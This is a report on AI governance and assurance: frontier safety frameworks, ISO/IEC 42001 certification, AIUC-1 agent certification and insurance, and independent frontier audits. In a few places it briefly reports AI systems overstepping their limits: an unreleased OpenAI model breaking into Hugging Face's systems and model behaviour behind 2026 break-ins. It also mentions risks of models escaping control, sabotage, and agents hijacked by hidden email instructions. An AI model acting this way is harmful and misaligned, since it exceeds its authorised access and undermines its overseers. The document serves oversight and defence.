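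Signing the code is voluntary, but the duties behind it apply to every provider of such models in the EU. Until a harmonised standard is available, a company that signs can use the code to show that it complies. Meta has to show compliance by some other adequate means. The Act lets the Commission enforce these duties from 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also demand documents, so a company that calls a model's remaining risk acceptable may have to defend that judgement to the Commission.

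### Anthropic's decision to stop promising a pause

Anthropic's original framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, contained a stronger promise than most. According to GovAI, the company committed to pause developing and deploying its models if it could not put adequate protections in place before the models reached the next level of danger. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally.

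Anthropic (2026) presented the new version as a way to keep what had worked, fix what had not and make its decisions more transparent. Its main argument, set out in the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), is that if a careful company stops while its competitors carry on, the companies with the weakest protections set the pace, and the world may end up less safe. The new policy has rules for choosing outside reviewers and giving them access, and an appendix on commitments that relate to competitors.

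Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defends the change in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He points out that the company could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions warned it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. But he concedes that it was easy to get the impression of a company "binding ourselves to the mast".

The argument about competition is serious, because a pause by one company would not stop the others. But the same argument applied in 2023. A promise to pause matters only when pausing would hurt the company, and competition is the main reason it would. If a company withdraws the promise for that reason, outsiders should put less weight on its other promises and on similar ones from its competitors. The warning in the earlier versions makes the change more honest, but it also suggests that the promise was always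 weaker than it sounded.

OpenAI's rule on halting work was still in force in August, but the practical difference between OpenAI and Anthropic may be smaller than it looks. OpenAI stopped some of its work for a few weeks and decided for itself when to resume, and Anthropic could do the same even though it has not promised to.

Both companies can also rewrite their rules at any time. Anthropic lists four more versions of its policy between April and July 2026 and notes that the May version revised a threshold for chemical and biological weapons. Frequent changes are reasonable when models improve this quickly, but anyone checking whether a company kept its commitments has to find the version that applied on the day a model was released.

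### Grades for frameworks and for conduct

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by Stelling, Murray and colleagues, is the most detailed grading of these documents. They scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in older, safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52 percent. Almost none of the companies had stated in numbers how much risk they would tolerate.

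These grades partly reflect the graders' own views. Some graders had worked on the proposal for paired indicators, and a framework built on capability thresholds alone was bound to score badly. The finding that companies could raise their scores just by copying one another is harder to dismiss, because copying requires no new methods.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of AI, grades companies more broadly. In its December 2025 AI Safety Index, Anthropic and OpenAI got the highest overall grade, a C+. No company did better than a D on preparing for AI that could threaten human survival.

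A company can write a good framework and ignore it, so it is more useful to know whether companies do what they promised. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores 16 companies on promises they made to the US government in 2023 and 2024. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was a little over 50 percent. The companies did worst on protecting their models' weights, the files a thief would need to run a copy. The average for that was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero.

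The researchers could score only what companies had made public. A company that protects its model weights well but doesn't disclose how would have scored zero, the same as a company that leaves them exposed. Someone would have to inspect security inside the companies to tell the two apart.

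## Certifying an organisation under ISO/IEC 42001

To get an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, an organisation must let outside auditors examine how it manages AI. Any organisation that provides or uses AI can apply. Law firms, medical device makers and advertising agencies, as well as AI developers, have adopted the standard, according to Manimbo and Sigman's *AI Governance and ISO 42001 FAQs* (2026). Manimbo and Sigman both work for Schellman, a US certification body.

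Suppose the company that sells the CV-screening tool decides to apply.

### Setting the scope

The company first decides which part of its work the certificate will cover. The standard requires it to consider its circumstances and the needs of interested parties, and to put the scope in writing (ISO, 2023). Within those limits, the company could include all its AI work, or include the CV tool and leave out a newer product that scores video interviews. If the scope covers a single department, "top management" in the standard means the head of that department, so the chief executive may have little involvement.

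The company also has to determine its role. A developer that trains a model has different responsibilities from a firm that builds a product on someone else's model or only uses one. Manimbo and Sigman explain that the final scope names the company's role, the function the AI supports and the AI systems covered.

### The seven clauses

The requirements are in clauses 4 to 10 of the standard. ISO 9001 for quality and ISO/IEC 27001 for information security have the same structure, so a company that already follows one of them can reuse many of its procedures. For the hiring company, the clauses might work like this:

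| Clause | Main requirements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 4. Context | Determine the company's role, the interested parties and the scope | The company lists job applicants as an interested party, although they are not its customers |
| 5. Leadership | Set an AI policy and assign responsibilities | Management names a person to report on how well the system works |
| 6. Planning | Set risk criteria, assess and treat risks, assess effects on people | Management sets the ceiling of 8 percent for wrongful rejections |
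| 7. Support | Provide resources, competent staff and documents | Engineers learn how to test for bias |
| 8. Operation | Carry out the plans | Engineers retrain the model and repeat the risk assessment |
| 9. Performance evaluation | Monitor, run internal audits, hold management reviews | Recruiters check a sample of rejected CVs |
| 10. Improvement | Correct failures and remove their causes | After an update skips its bias test, the company changes its release procedure |

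Clause 6 matters most to the people the tool is used to evaluate. It requires the company to consider consequences for individuals and societies as well as consequences for itself, such as lawsuits and lost customers. The company must also assess how the tool's intended use and foreseeable misuse could affect people.

As under the European draft standard, the company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, and its management approves the risk that remains. The company also chooses its own methods. ISO avoids specific guidance on management processes and lets companies draw on their own experience and on other standards, such as ISO/IEC 23894 for risk management.

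### Choosing the controls

A control is any measure that maintains or changes a risk. Annex A of the standard lists 38 of them under nine objectives, as *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) notes. The controls cover matters such as data, transparency, impact assessment and supplier relations.

The company works out which controls its risks require, then checks them against Annex A to make sure it has not missed any. It can leave out a listed control if it gives a reason, and it can add controls of its own. For example, the hiring company might add a rule that recruiters read every low-ranked application with an employment gap. The company records these choices and the reasons for them in a Statement of Applicability.

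Manimbo and Sigman expect nearly all the controls to apply to any organisation, though to different extents. For instance, if the hiring company built its tool on another firm's language model, the two firms might share responsibility for some controls on the model's development.

A company may leave out a control if its risk assessment did not find the control necessary, so the statement of applicability is only as good as that assessment. If nobody at the company thought of job applicants returning from caring leave, the company could sincerely conclude that it needs no control to protect them. A good auditor may notice the gap, but only if the auditor thinks of those applicants.

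### The audit

The company applies to a certification body, which selects auditors who know the relevant technology and business. Before the audit, the certification body asks whether the company intends to withhold anything confidential, such as source code or raw data. ISO/IEC 42006, the standard for bodies that certify AI management systems, then requires it to decide whether it can audit the company adequately without that material. If it can't, the audit has to wait until the two sides agree on access. This is a reasonable way to protect trade secrets, but a company can therefore obtain a certificate from auditors who never saw its source code.

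ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers of management systems, divides the first audit into two stages. In stage 1, the auditors review the company's documents and judge whether it is ready for the full audit. In stage 2, they interview people and sample records to check whether staff follow the documented procedures and whether the procedures work. At the hiring company, they might pick three recent model updates and ask for the bias test that the company's procedure requires for each.

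If one test is missing, the auditors record a nonconformity, which is a failure to meet a requirement. A nonconformity is major if it affects the management system's ability to achieve its intended results, and otherwise minor. One missing test might be minor, but never testing for bias when the company's own policy requires it would probably be major.

The company must run the missing test, find out why the engineers skipped it, and prevent that from happening again, for instance by making the software block the release of untested updates. For a major nonconformity, the certifier has to verify the remedy before it issues a certificate. If it can't do so within six months of the end of stage 2, it has to repeat that stage. For a minor nonconformity, the certifier only has to accept the company's plan for a remedy. Someone who did not take part in the audit then decides whether to certify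 the company.

### A real certificate

LL-C's *Certificate No. 450027* (2026) shows what a company receives at the end of the process. LL-C, a certifier, issued it to Auditdata, a company in Copenhagen. Its scope covers "Use of Artificial Intelligence to support software development, operation, and continual improvement of products", along with the use of AI in Auditdata's consulting services and internal processes. This scope describes how Auditdata's staff use AI in their work, though a customer who saw only the words "ISO/IEC 42001 certified" might assume that the certificate was about AI inside the company's products.

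The on-site audit ended on 2 April 2026, and LL-C made its decision a week later. The certificate cites version 2 of the Statement of Applicability, dated 12 March, but doesn't list the controls in it. A customer who wants to know which controls Auditdata chose has to ask for the statement.

The certificate is valid until 8 April 2029, and the first surveillance audit is due by 9 April 2027. Certificates usually run for three years, with a smaller audit each year and a full renewal at the end. If only part of the company's work stops meeting the requirements, the certifier can reduce the certificate's scope instead of withdrawing it.

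LL-C also states, as ISO/IEC 42006 requires, that the certificate does not authorise the company to label products, processes or services. The hiring company could therefore announce that it has a certified management system but couldn't put a "certified" label on its CV tool.

### Who checks the certifier

ISO does not issue certificates, so the quality of an audit depends on the certification body. ISO/IEC 17021-1 already required certifiers of all management systems to be competent and impartial. ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO, 2025) added rules for certifying AI management systems. A certifier may not advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. It also may not carry out their internal audits under another name or outsource the certification work.

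Each auditor needs at least four years of work experience in information technology or data protection, at least one year of experience with AI systems, 24 hours of relevant training, and experience of auditing management systems. A team leader would normally have taken part in three ISO/IEC 42001 audits, but for a transitional period, three information-security audits can count instead. This exception is hard to avoid with a new standard because somebody has to lead the first audits, but it means some early certificates may come from teams whose leader was new to auditing AI management. One year of AI experience is also not much for judging whether a bias test was sound.

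Accreditation bodies check whether certifiers follow these rules. Every year, they review the certifier's procedures and watch its auditors at work, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *ISO 42001 Lessons Learned from Auditing and Implementing the Framework*. India's accreditor, NABCB, uses a checklist that covers the two standards clause by clause, the *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026). Under one clause, if a consultancy that has a relationship with the certifier has advised a client on its management system, the certifier should normally wait two years before certifying that system.

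A harder conflict of interest remains because the company pays its certifier and can choose a more lenient one next time. The clauses that NABCB applies require a certifier to examine its sources of income and show that financial pressure does not compromise its impartiality. These requirements may discourage obvious abuses, but the certifier still depends on fees from the companies it certifies.

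### Accredited and unaccredited certificates

The British Standards Institution (BSI) announced on 17 November 2025 that the UK Accreditation Service (UKAS) had accredited it to certify AI management systems (BSI, 2025). CEPA dates the accreditation to January 2026, the month BMTA's *BSI achieves first UKAS accreditation for AI management system certification* (2026) reported it. BSI also had Dutch accreditation by the time of its November announcement, and it added accreditation from the US accreditor ANAB in March 2026.

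UKAS made its decision after a pilot. During the pilot, UKAS listed seven certifiers that were close to finishing, including BSI and Schellman, and mentioned 12 more in a second group. UKAS assessors watched audits in the UK, the US, China and India.

Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, reports that accreditation and certification began in the US, South Korea, India, the Netherlands and Singapore before ISO/IEC 42006, which sets AI-specific rules for auditors, came out in July 2025. The earliest accredited certificates, including those of AWS and Anthropic, therefore predate the final rules. Certifiers can apply the newer rules to those companies in later surveillance audits.

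An unaccredited certifier may do good work, but no accreditor has checked its competence or independence. BSI has warned of a possible "wild west" of unchecked or unaccredited providers, though it competes with them and so has an interest in the warning. Still, a buyer can't easily tell from a certificate whether the audit was careful. To check for accreditation, the buyer can look for the accreditor's name on the certificate and search IAF CertSearch, a database of accredited certificates.

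Even when accredited, these certificates are not yet fully recognised internationally. For older standards, accreditors have agreed to treat one another's accreditations as equivalent. Japan AISI reported in 2026 that accreditors in the Asia-Pacific region had decided to add AI management systems to their agreement, and that the global association was still considering it. A buyer in one country may therefore have to decide how much to trust a foreign accreditation.

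### How many companies have a certificate

There is no official count of organisations certified under ISO/IEC 42001. NovelVista's *$440M Market Growth, the Rise of ISO/IEC 42001* (2026) repeats an industry estimate of about 350 worldwide by mid-2026, and ISMS.online put the number at fewer than 500 early in the year. NovelVista sells training in the standard, and neither company explains how the organisations were counted, so the figures show only that the number was probably in the hundreds.

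By comparison, GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) gives 96,709 certificates for the information-security standard ISO/IEC 27001, more than 270 times NovelVista's figure. The survey covers 16 standards but not ISO/IEC 42001. Counts for older standards are unreliable too. Workplace-safety certificates apparently rose from 185,166 in 2023 to 542,527 in 2024. Much of that rise may come from changes in reporting, since ISO (2017) says its totals fluctuate with the number of certifiers that take part.

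Many more companies claim to follow ISO/IEC 42001 than hold a certificate. In a BSI survey of business leaders, 26 percent said their organisation was taking steps to align with the standard. Such a claim is easy to make because no outsider checks it.

The certificates of the large AI companies have quite different scopes:

- AWS announced its certificate in November 2024. It covers four services: Amazon Bedrock, Amazon Q Business, Amazon Textract and Amazon Transcribe. The first surveillance audit, a year later, produced no findings.
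- Salesforce's *ISO 42001:2023* page names the Salesforce AI Platform, Agentforce and Slack AI.
- Anthropic (2025) announced in January 2025 that Schellman had certified its AI management system. A help page from Anthropic lists the certificate among the credentials for commercial products such as Claude for Work, and refers users of Claude Free, Pro and Max to a separate page.

A business cannot assume that the certificate covers an AWS service outside those four, even if AWS manages it in the same way.

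### What a certificate shows

An accredited certificate is good evidence that the company had the required processes at the time of the audit and that staff followed them in the records the auditors sampled. It is much weaker evidence that a particular AI system is safe. The auditors can confirm, without repeating the test, that the hiring company tested its tool for bias, and they may accept a badly chosen ceiling as long as the company set it through the proper process. Even a control that the company follows may not work, and ISO's definition of "control" notes that controls "may not always exert the intended or assumed modifying effect".

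A company can have a conforming management system and still overlook a dangerous combination of circumstances, as Anthropic's experience illustrates. Anthropic presented its certificate as independent validation of a framework that included rigorous testing to verify that systems behave as intended, but its pre-release tests missed how severe the behaviour behind the 2026 break-ins was. This doesn't mean that Schellman audited badly. Anthropic's later changes to its testing are the kind of correction that clause 10 requires.

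The certificate doesn't show that an AI system is lawful either. ISO/IEC 42001 is not a harmonised standard, so following it doesn't create a presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a company with an ISO/IEC 42001 management system will already have done much of the work that the European standards require. It would still need to meet those standards, such as EN 18286 on quality management, to gain the presumption. Employment law also applies to the hiring company's tool whether or not the company is certified.

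### The case for certifying management, and the paperwork objection

Certifying how an organisation manages AI makes sense because AI products change quickly. A test of the CV tool covers only the version tested, but a sound procedure for testing updates should help with all later versions. A management system can also prevent some ordinary failures. The housing agency that Kim and colleagues studied had lost knowledge about its AI system when staff left. Clear roles and good records would have reduced this problem.

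Certification is easier for companies that can build on existing systems. In *TVS Sidekick* (2025), the logistics company TVS SCS UK describes how it built on its information-security procedures when it introduced an AI assistant. It already had a method for assessing risks, but keeping up with current AI risks was one of the main challenges. CEPA warns that small vendors may struggle to afford consultants and auditors, especially if they must also meet the European standards. A certificate may therefore partly reflect a company's size and budget.

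The main objection to this kind of certification is that it rewards paperwork. Auditors need documents, so a firm that manages its risks carefully but keeps poor records may do worse than one that keeps excellent records but makes little effort to understand its product. *CORTEX* (2025) adds that the standard has no technical classification of the ways AI can fail and no method for scoring a system's risk. Two auditors could therefore reasonably disagree about whether a company's list of risks is adequate.

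A company could meet most of the standard's requirements without much evidence that its practices are mature. *CEDAR-42001* (2026) illustrates this by breaking the standard into 159 questions and applying them to an invented company called Meridian. Meridian conformed on 89.9 percent of the items, but only 34.3 percent of those conforming items also reached the study's category of high assurance, mostly because there was little evidence of monitoring, improvement and coordination between different parts of the system. Other ways of scoring put that share between 22.4 and 46.2 percent. Because Meridian is invented and a single analyst wrote the questions, the study can't establish how common the problem is.

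Research on real companies is scarce. *CORTEX* cites two early studies, one in logistics (Mazzinghy and colleagues) and one in clinical settings (Ranjbar and colleagues), that report gains in resilience, reputation and customer trust after companies adopted the standard. These gains mostly benefit the company. Its reputation can improve without a drop in its rate of harmful errors, and customers may trust a certificate more than they should. Better evidence will take time because accredited certification began only in 2024–2025 (*LAAF*, 2026).

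Japan AISI describes a white paper by Microsoft and the accounting firm EY that proposes "joint certification" for a privacy standard structured like ISO/IEC 42001. Certifiers would audit the main clauses as a management system, as they do now, but assess the controls in the annex under the rules for certifying products. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the same approach might require the hiring company's auditors to check whether the retrained tool rejects fewer returning carers, as well as whether somebody approved the test report.

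## Certifying a single AI product or agent

A company with a certified management system can still sell a bad product, so some buyers want evidence about the product itself. This evidence is especially important for AI agents, which take actions such as issuing a refund or changing a booking without a person approving each step.

AIUC-1 is a private standard for these agents. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American start-up, launched it in July 2025. *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* (Goldman, 2025) describes the company's plan to offer a standard, audits and liability insurance together. One founder had been an early Anthropic employee, and another the chief operating officer of the evaluator METR.

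### What AIUC-1 requires

AIUC revises the standard every quarter. The release of 15 July 2026 accompanies AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, a filing to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. It contains 51 active requirements in six areas. For a customer-service agent that can issue refunds, they might work like this:

| Area | Requirements | Example |
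|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | The agent can't show one customer another customer's records |
| Security | 10 | A hidden instruction in an email doesn't take control of the agent |
| Safety | 12 | The agent doesn't give medical advice or insult people |
| Reliability | 4 | The agent doesn't invent a refund policy |
| Accountability | 15 | A named person approves a change of model |
| Society | 2 | Nobody can use the agent to help plan a cyberattack |

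Each requirement comes with more specific controls. The July text lists roughly 180 controls, of which about two thirds are things a company "should" do and the rest are things it "may" do. These figures don't match a reported total of 130 controls, half of them mandatory. Some of the confusion comes from terminology. LatticeFlow AI's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard* gives 49 "controls" for the January 2026 version, apparently counting what AIUC calls requirements. AIUC keeps the official list of mandatory and supplemental items in an online registry, and the requirements that apply depend on the agent.

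The requirement on unsafe tool calls combines company controls with outside testing. A tool call is an agent's use of other software, in this case the payment system. The company should restrict the agent to approved tools, cap the size or number of its transactions, and record every call. An outside tester then tries to make the agent issue refunds it shouldn't. As a supplemental control, the company may also require a person to approve sensitive payments.

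Several other safeguards are optional. According to AIUC, a company can choose whether to include the requirements to flag high-risk outputs for human review and to let users intervene while the agent is working. A buyer could easily assume that every certified agent has both.

The two requirements on society are also weaker than they sound. For help with biological or chemical weapons, the only thing a firm "should" do is provide test results from the developer of the underlying model. This makes sense for a small firm that builds on someone else's model, but the certificate then adds little to what the developer has already reported.

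### Who does the testing

Outside auditors examine the company's controls. AIUC runs the technical tests itself, reviews all the material and issues the certificate. Schellman, which also certified Anthropic's management system, was the first authorised auditor. BSI also offers the controls audit, through its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, and the accounting firm Sensiba has provisional accreditation.

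The auditors look more closely at the product than auditors of a management system have to. Sensiba says product auditors must review the agent's production code, configuration and logs.

The technical tests imitate attacks and past failures. AIUC's founders, Rune Kvist and Rajiv Dattani, explained the method in The Cognitive Revolution's *Underwriting Superintelligence*, an interview whose host had invested in AIUC. Their staff keep a database of real incidents, such as Air Canada's chatbot inventing a refund policy, and of failures that researchers have produced in experiments. They turn these into test scenarios and run them against the agent. The company seeking certification fixes what it can, and AIUC tests the agent again.

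Kvist said that agents sometimes fail up to 25 percent of attacks of a certain kind in the first round, and that fixes often cut the failure rate by 90 percent. If both figures applied to the same agent, its rate would fall from 25 to 2.5 percent. This improvement is probably the best argument for the scheme, because the company gets a better product as well as a certificate.

The improvement may be smaller against real attackers, who change their methods when a defence stops them. The interviewer cited a study, *The Attacker Moves Second*, in which human attackers eventually got past every defence they faced. Kvist replied that no system is unbreakable and that when to stop testing is a judgement call, guided by how much assurance buyers will pay for. This means that commercial demand partly determines how thorough the tests are.

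ElevenLabs, which sells voice agents, says its agents underwent 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories, "confirming their robustness". The announcement omits how many tests the agents failed and how serious the failures were. A buyer should ask for those results, since the number of tests doesn't show how the agents performed.

### How long a certificate lasts and what it covers

A certificate lasts twelve months, and the company must undergo new technical tests at least every three months to keep it. This suits agents better than a yearly check would, because their makers often change the model or the instructions. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026), from a firm that sells AI security testing, notes that AIUC has published no procedure for a failed quarterly test. A certificate would mean much less if a company could keep it despite repeated failures.

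The cost depends on the product. Kvist broadly agreed with the interviewer's guess that prices range from five to six figures. Companies can save effort by building on a certified platform. ElevenLabs says that agents built on its platform are up to 75 percent of the way to certification, and that one customer completed the process in four weeks.

In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security specialist Lenny Zeltser points out that the standard doesn't define "AI agent". The vendor decides which agent to submit, with which tools and data, so it could certify an agent that only answers questions and then sell a version that also issues refunds. Zeltser advises buyers to check which agent, tools, model versions and data the audit covered, and to ask for the latest quarterly results.

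Even if the scope is well chosen, the buyer may set up the agent differently from the way it was certified. AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that a provider's certificate doesn't show that a bank has configured and controlled the agent properly in its own systems. AIUC's founders said they were experimenting with certifying individual deployments, which would partly address this problem but cost more.

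### How a certificate could affect an insurance premium

Many companies don't know whether their existing insurance covers mistakes by an AI agent. Rosanes (2026) warns in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* that conventional policies were not designed for such agents and that disputes may already be developing. Kvist and Dattani compare the situation to the early 2000s, when insurers and customers spent years in court over whether ordinary policies covered computer failures, and cyber insurance eventually became a separate product.

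When AIUC launched, Insurance Journal (2025) reported that the cost and availability of insurance would depend directly on audit results, with better terms for safer systems. Kvist compared this to cheaper car insurance for drivers whose cars have airbags.

Insurers have records of millions of car accidents but no comparable record for AI agents, so AIUC wants them to use its test results instead. The tests show how an agent fails, and insurers already know roughly what a data leak or a lawsuit costs.

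This supplies only part of the calculation. Suppose that 2 percent of attempts to extract private data from an agent succeed in testing, and that each success would cost $100,000. If the agent faces 50 such attempts a year, the expected loss is:

50 × 0.02 × $100,000 = $100,000

With 500 attempts, it is $1 million. The test provides the 2 percent but not the number of attempts, and underestimating that number could make the premium ten times too low. The 2 percent is also uncertain, because real attackers won't use the same methods as the testers. The results are probably more useful for ranking agents by risk than for setting a premium.

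### The first policy and the missing loss data

ElevenLabs announced the first insurance policy based on AIUC-1 in February 2026. It covers data leaks, unauthorised advice, and hallucinations (false statements by the agent) that cause financial loss, according to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026). ElevenLabs's announcement doesn't give the insurer's name, the premium, or the limit (the most the insurer will pay). Without the limit, a customer can't tell whether the policy would cover a serious failure or only a small one.

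Such cover is also available without an AIUC-1 certificate. The insurance market Lloyd's of London lists Armilla, a Canadian firm that specialises in liability insurance for AI errors, including hallucinations and declining model performance (Lloyd's' *Armilla AI*).

No published loss data yet show that certified agents fail less often than others. AIUC's figures on improvement come from its own tests, not from insurance claims or incidents in use. Dattani said insurers may not see most losses from AI, since companies often write off the small ones.

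Claims records will eventually help show whether certification works, but they could mislead. Careful companies may be more likely to seek certification, so their agents might have fewer accidents even if certification changed nothing. A fair comparison would measure accidents per task for certified and uncertified agents that do similar work. Insurers are well placed to collect this information, and AIUC could strengthen its case considerably by persuading them to publish it.

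### The conflict of interest

AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the related insurance. Zeltser cites the security researcher Zack Korman, who argues that this creates a conflict of interest at every step. Zeltser compares the arrangement to that of credit rating agencies, which took fees from the companies they rated and gave many bad investments high ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

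AIUC also helps its customers pass. Dattani said that AIUC worked closely with one customer, which had two or three employees, to put the required security measures in place and fix the problems that testing had found. This is useful to a small firm, but AIUC is then partly judging its own advice, which certifiers for ISO/IEC 42001 are not allowed to do.

The founders reply that insurance gives them "skin in the game". Kvist said the rating agency Moody's had only trust at stake, whereas AIUC will lose money if the agents it certifies cause large losses. He pointed to Underwriters Laboratories, which insurers funded around 1900 to test electrical products because they were paying for fire damage.

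Unlike those insurers, AIUC doesn't pay the claims. Dattani said it would become a managing general agent, a firm that designs and sells policies on behalf of insurers. The insurers bear the losses and pay AIUC based on their profit. Mindgard says AIUC also earns commission on the premiums.

Suppose that in one year insurers collect $1 million in premiums on certified agents, pay $400,000 in claims, and give AIUC a fifth of the remaining $600,000, or $120,000. If claims were $5 million instead, the insurers would lose $4 million and AIUC would miss out on its $120,000. Claims of $20 million would cost AIUC the same $120,000. If 20 customers each paid $50,000 for certification, they would bring in $1 million, so AIUC could lose more by turning customers away than by certifying a bad agent.

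The policy limit weakens the incentive further. If an agent causes $40 million of harm under a policy with a $5 million limit, the other $35 million falls on its maker, the maker's customers or the people harmed. Neither the insurers nor AIUC would save anything by reducing the harm from $40 million to $10 million. Reinsurance, which insurers buy to pass on part of their risk, has a similar effect. An insurer that passes on 80 percent of a $5 million claim pays only $1 million, so it has less reason to check AIUC's work. The reinsurer has a reason to check, but it is less directly involved in the testing.

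The founders' stronger argument is that AIUC could lose its partners. Kvist said that after large losses, insurers would refuse to work with AIUC and it would go out of business. That is a serious threat to a young company, and a bigger loss than one year's commission. But the penalty would come only after the losses had occurred and someone had traced them to poor testing. It also depends on AIUC's reputation, which is much like the trust Kvist considered too weak to restrain Moody's.

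Insurance gives AIUC no direct reason to worry about certified agents that nobody insures, or about harm that never leads to a claim, such as unfair rejections that job applicants never discover.

The founders' reply is partly right, because their incentives are better than those of a certifier that earns only fees, especially for common, moderately expensive failures such as wrong refunds. The reply is weak for rare disasters and hidden harms. AIUC discloses its commercial interest and warns that relying on a few assurance providers can create "correlated false confidence". An accreditor independent of AIUC and published results from failed tests would answer the objection better than the insurance does.

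### Other product schemes

IEEE, an international association of engineers, runs an ethics certification scheme called CertifAIEd, whose criteria cover transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy. An assessor authorised by IEEE checks evidence about the product against these criteria, so the process is closer to a document review than to AIUC's simulated attacks. The City of Vienna was an early user, applying it to software that sorts customers' emails at its energy company. CertifAIEd covers fairness questions that matter less to an insurer, but it provides weaker evidence than AIUC's tests of how a product behaves under attack.

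Russia's 2021 AI ethics code allows developers and users of AI to set up voluntary certification and labelling schemes to show that their systems meet the law and the code. It doesn't specify a test, an assessor or a pass mark, so the meaning of a certificate would depend entirely on whoever created the scheme. Many Russian organisations have signed the code, but signing doesn't require any product to be tested, and the clause hasn't led to any widely known certificate.

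South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, gives companies a stronger reason to seek certification. Under Article 30, the government can support private bodies that verify and certify AI, and companies should try to obtain certification before they offer "high-impact" AI, such as systems used in health care or hiring. The article doesn't set the tests, but the Telecommunications Technology Association, a Korean standards body, already issues companies a voluntary certificate for trustworthy AI. Under the Act, public agencies are to give priority to certified products when they buy high-impact AI, so a company without certification may lose government customers.

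## Independent audits of frontier AI companies

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers a company's procedures, and an AIUC-1 certificate covers a single agent. Neither shows whether a frontier AI company keeps the promises in its safety framework. Outsiders often can't tell this from public information, but an auditor with access to the company's internal records could.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed proposal for independent audits of frontier AI companies. It proposes that outside experts use non-public information to verify a developer's safety and security claims, and to judge its systems and practices against relevant standards. Some of the 48 authors work for organisations that assess, certify or insure AI, including METR, Apollo Research, UL Solutions and AIUC. These organisations would gain work if audits became normal, which is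 a reason to read the proposal critically.

### What the auditors would examine

The proposed audits cover four categories of risk:

- **Intentional misuse**, such as criminals using a model for cyberattacks or fraud.
- **Unintended system behaviour**, such as an agent permanently deleting important files or a model escaping human control.
- **Information security**, such as the theft of a model's weights or of customers' data.
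- **Emergent social phenomena**, meaning harms that develop between people and AI systems, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot.

Brundage and colleagues compared this list with the 300 latest entries in the AI Incident Database. Every incident fit a category, except those that involved no frontier system, such as accidents with self-driving cars, and those that did little harm. This is a fairly weak check because an incident database records separate events, so it can miss harms that build up slowly. The proposal deliberately leaves out slow changes such as people losing skills by relying on AI.

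The auditors would also examine the company as a whole, because testing only its public chatbot could miss other risks. The company may be running a riskier research model internally, or it may give the chatbot a new tool a week after the test. A customer may build the chatbot into an agent that carries out a harmful task in steps that each look innocent. A thief who steals the weights can run the model without the company's safeguards. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for treating a correct finding about the chatbot as a finding about the whole company.

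OpenAI's experience in 2026 supports their argument. The model that broke into Hugging Face's systems was unreleased, so an audit of OpenAI's public products would not have covered it.

Auditors need to look at computing hardware and governance as well as models. Hardware records can reveal work that a company hasn't mentioned. For example, a company with 100,000 chips has 9 million chip-days available over 90 days. If its records account for only 7.5 million, the missing 1.5 million could run 50,000 chips for a month. The chips may have been idle or the records poorly kept, but the auditors would know to ask whether there was an undisclosed training run.

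### Four levels of assurance

An assurance level is how much confidence an audit's conclusion provides, based on the auditors' access and checks. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

| Level | Duration | Main access | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Outputs from several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off; some internal documents; key staff | $300,000–600,000 |
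| AAL-2, moderate | Months or more | Some of the internal workings of key systems; samples of training and test logs; records of decisions and incidents; staff in several departments | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, including their weights; training data; relevant internal messages; any decision or process | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | The same, plus tamper-evident logs, physical hardware and short-notice inspections | Several million dollars a year |

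At AAL-1, auditors run their own tests for dangerous capabilities but mostly trust what the company tells them. They could discover that a model can write working attack code, or that a policy plainly contradicts other documents. They would probably miss a capability that takes skill to draw out, and would not find a model the company had hidden.

At AAL-2, auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They repeat some of the company's tests, check that the model they examined is the one customers use, and compare records of decisions with the official policy. An AAL-2 audit of OpenAI could have examined whether staff specified adequate safeguards before continuing work on GPT-6 Astra, which outsiders can't verify. The auditors would still assume that the company wasn't deliberately deceiving them and that the records they sampled were typical.

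AAL-3 requires much less of that trust. Auditors monitor models and computing use continuously and review major decisions as the company makes them, so they should detect most concealment. AAL-4 is for cases where a company or government might spend heavily on cheating. Several separate teams would inspect facilities without warning and destroy sample chips to look for tampering. Brundage and colleagues suggest that such audits might one day verify compliance with an AI safety agreement between the United States and China.

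A higher assurance level means that an audit's conclusion is more reliable, but the conclusion may still be unfavourable. An AAL-3 audit could establish with great confidence that a company's safeguards are poor. Companies will be tempted to advertise the level as if it were a grade, so readers also need to know the conclusion.

### Why current practice reaches only the first level

Brundage and colleagues call AAL-1 the peak of current practice. When they surveyed the field in December 2025, most outside evaluators had the same access to models as ordinary users. Evaluators mainly ran one-off tests of models under private contracts, and seldom examined a company's decision-making or safety culture. One of the few assessments that Brundage and colleagues count as AAL-1 is METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. They acknowledge that some other industries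 would not consider an AAL-1 assessment a full audit.

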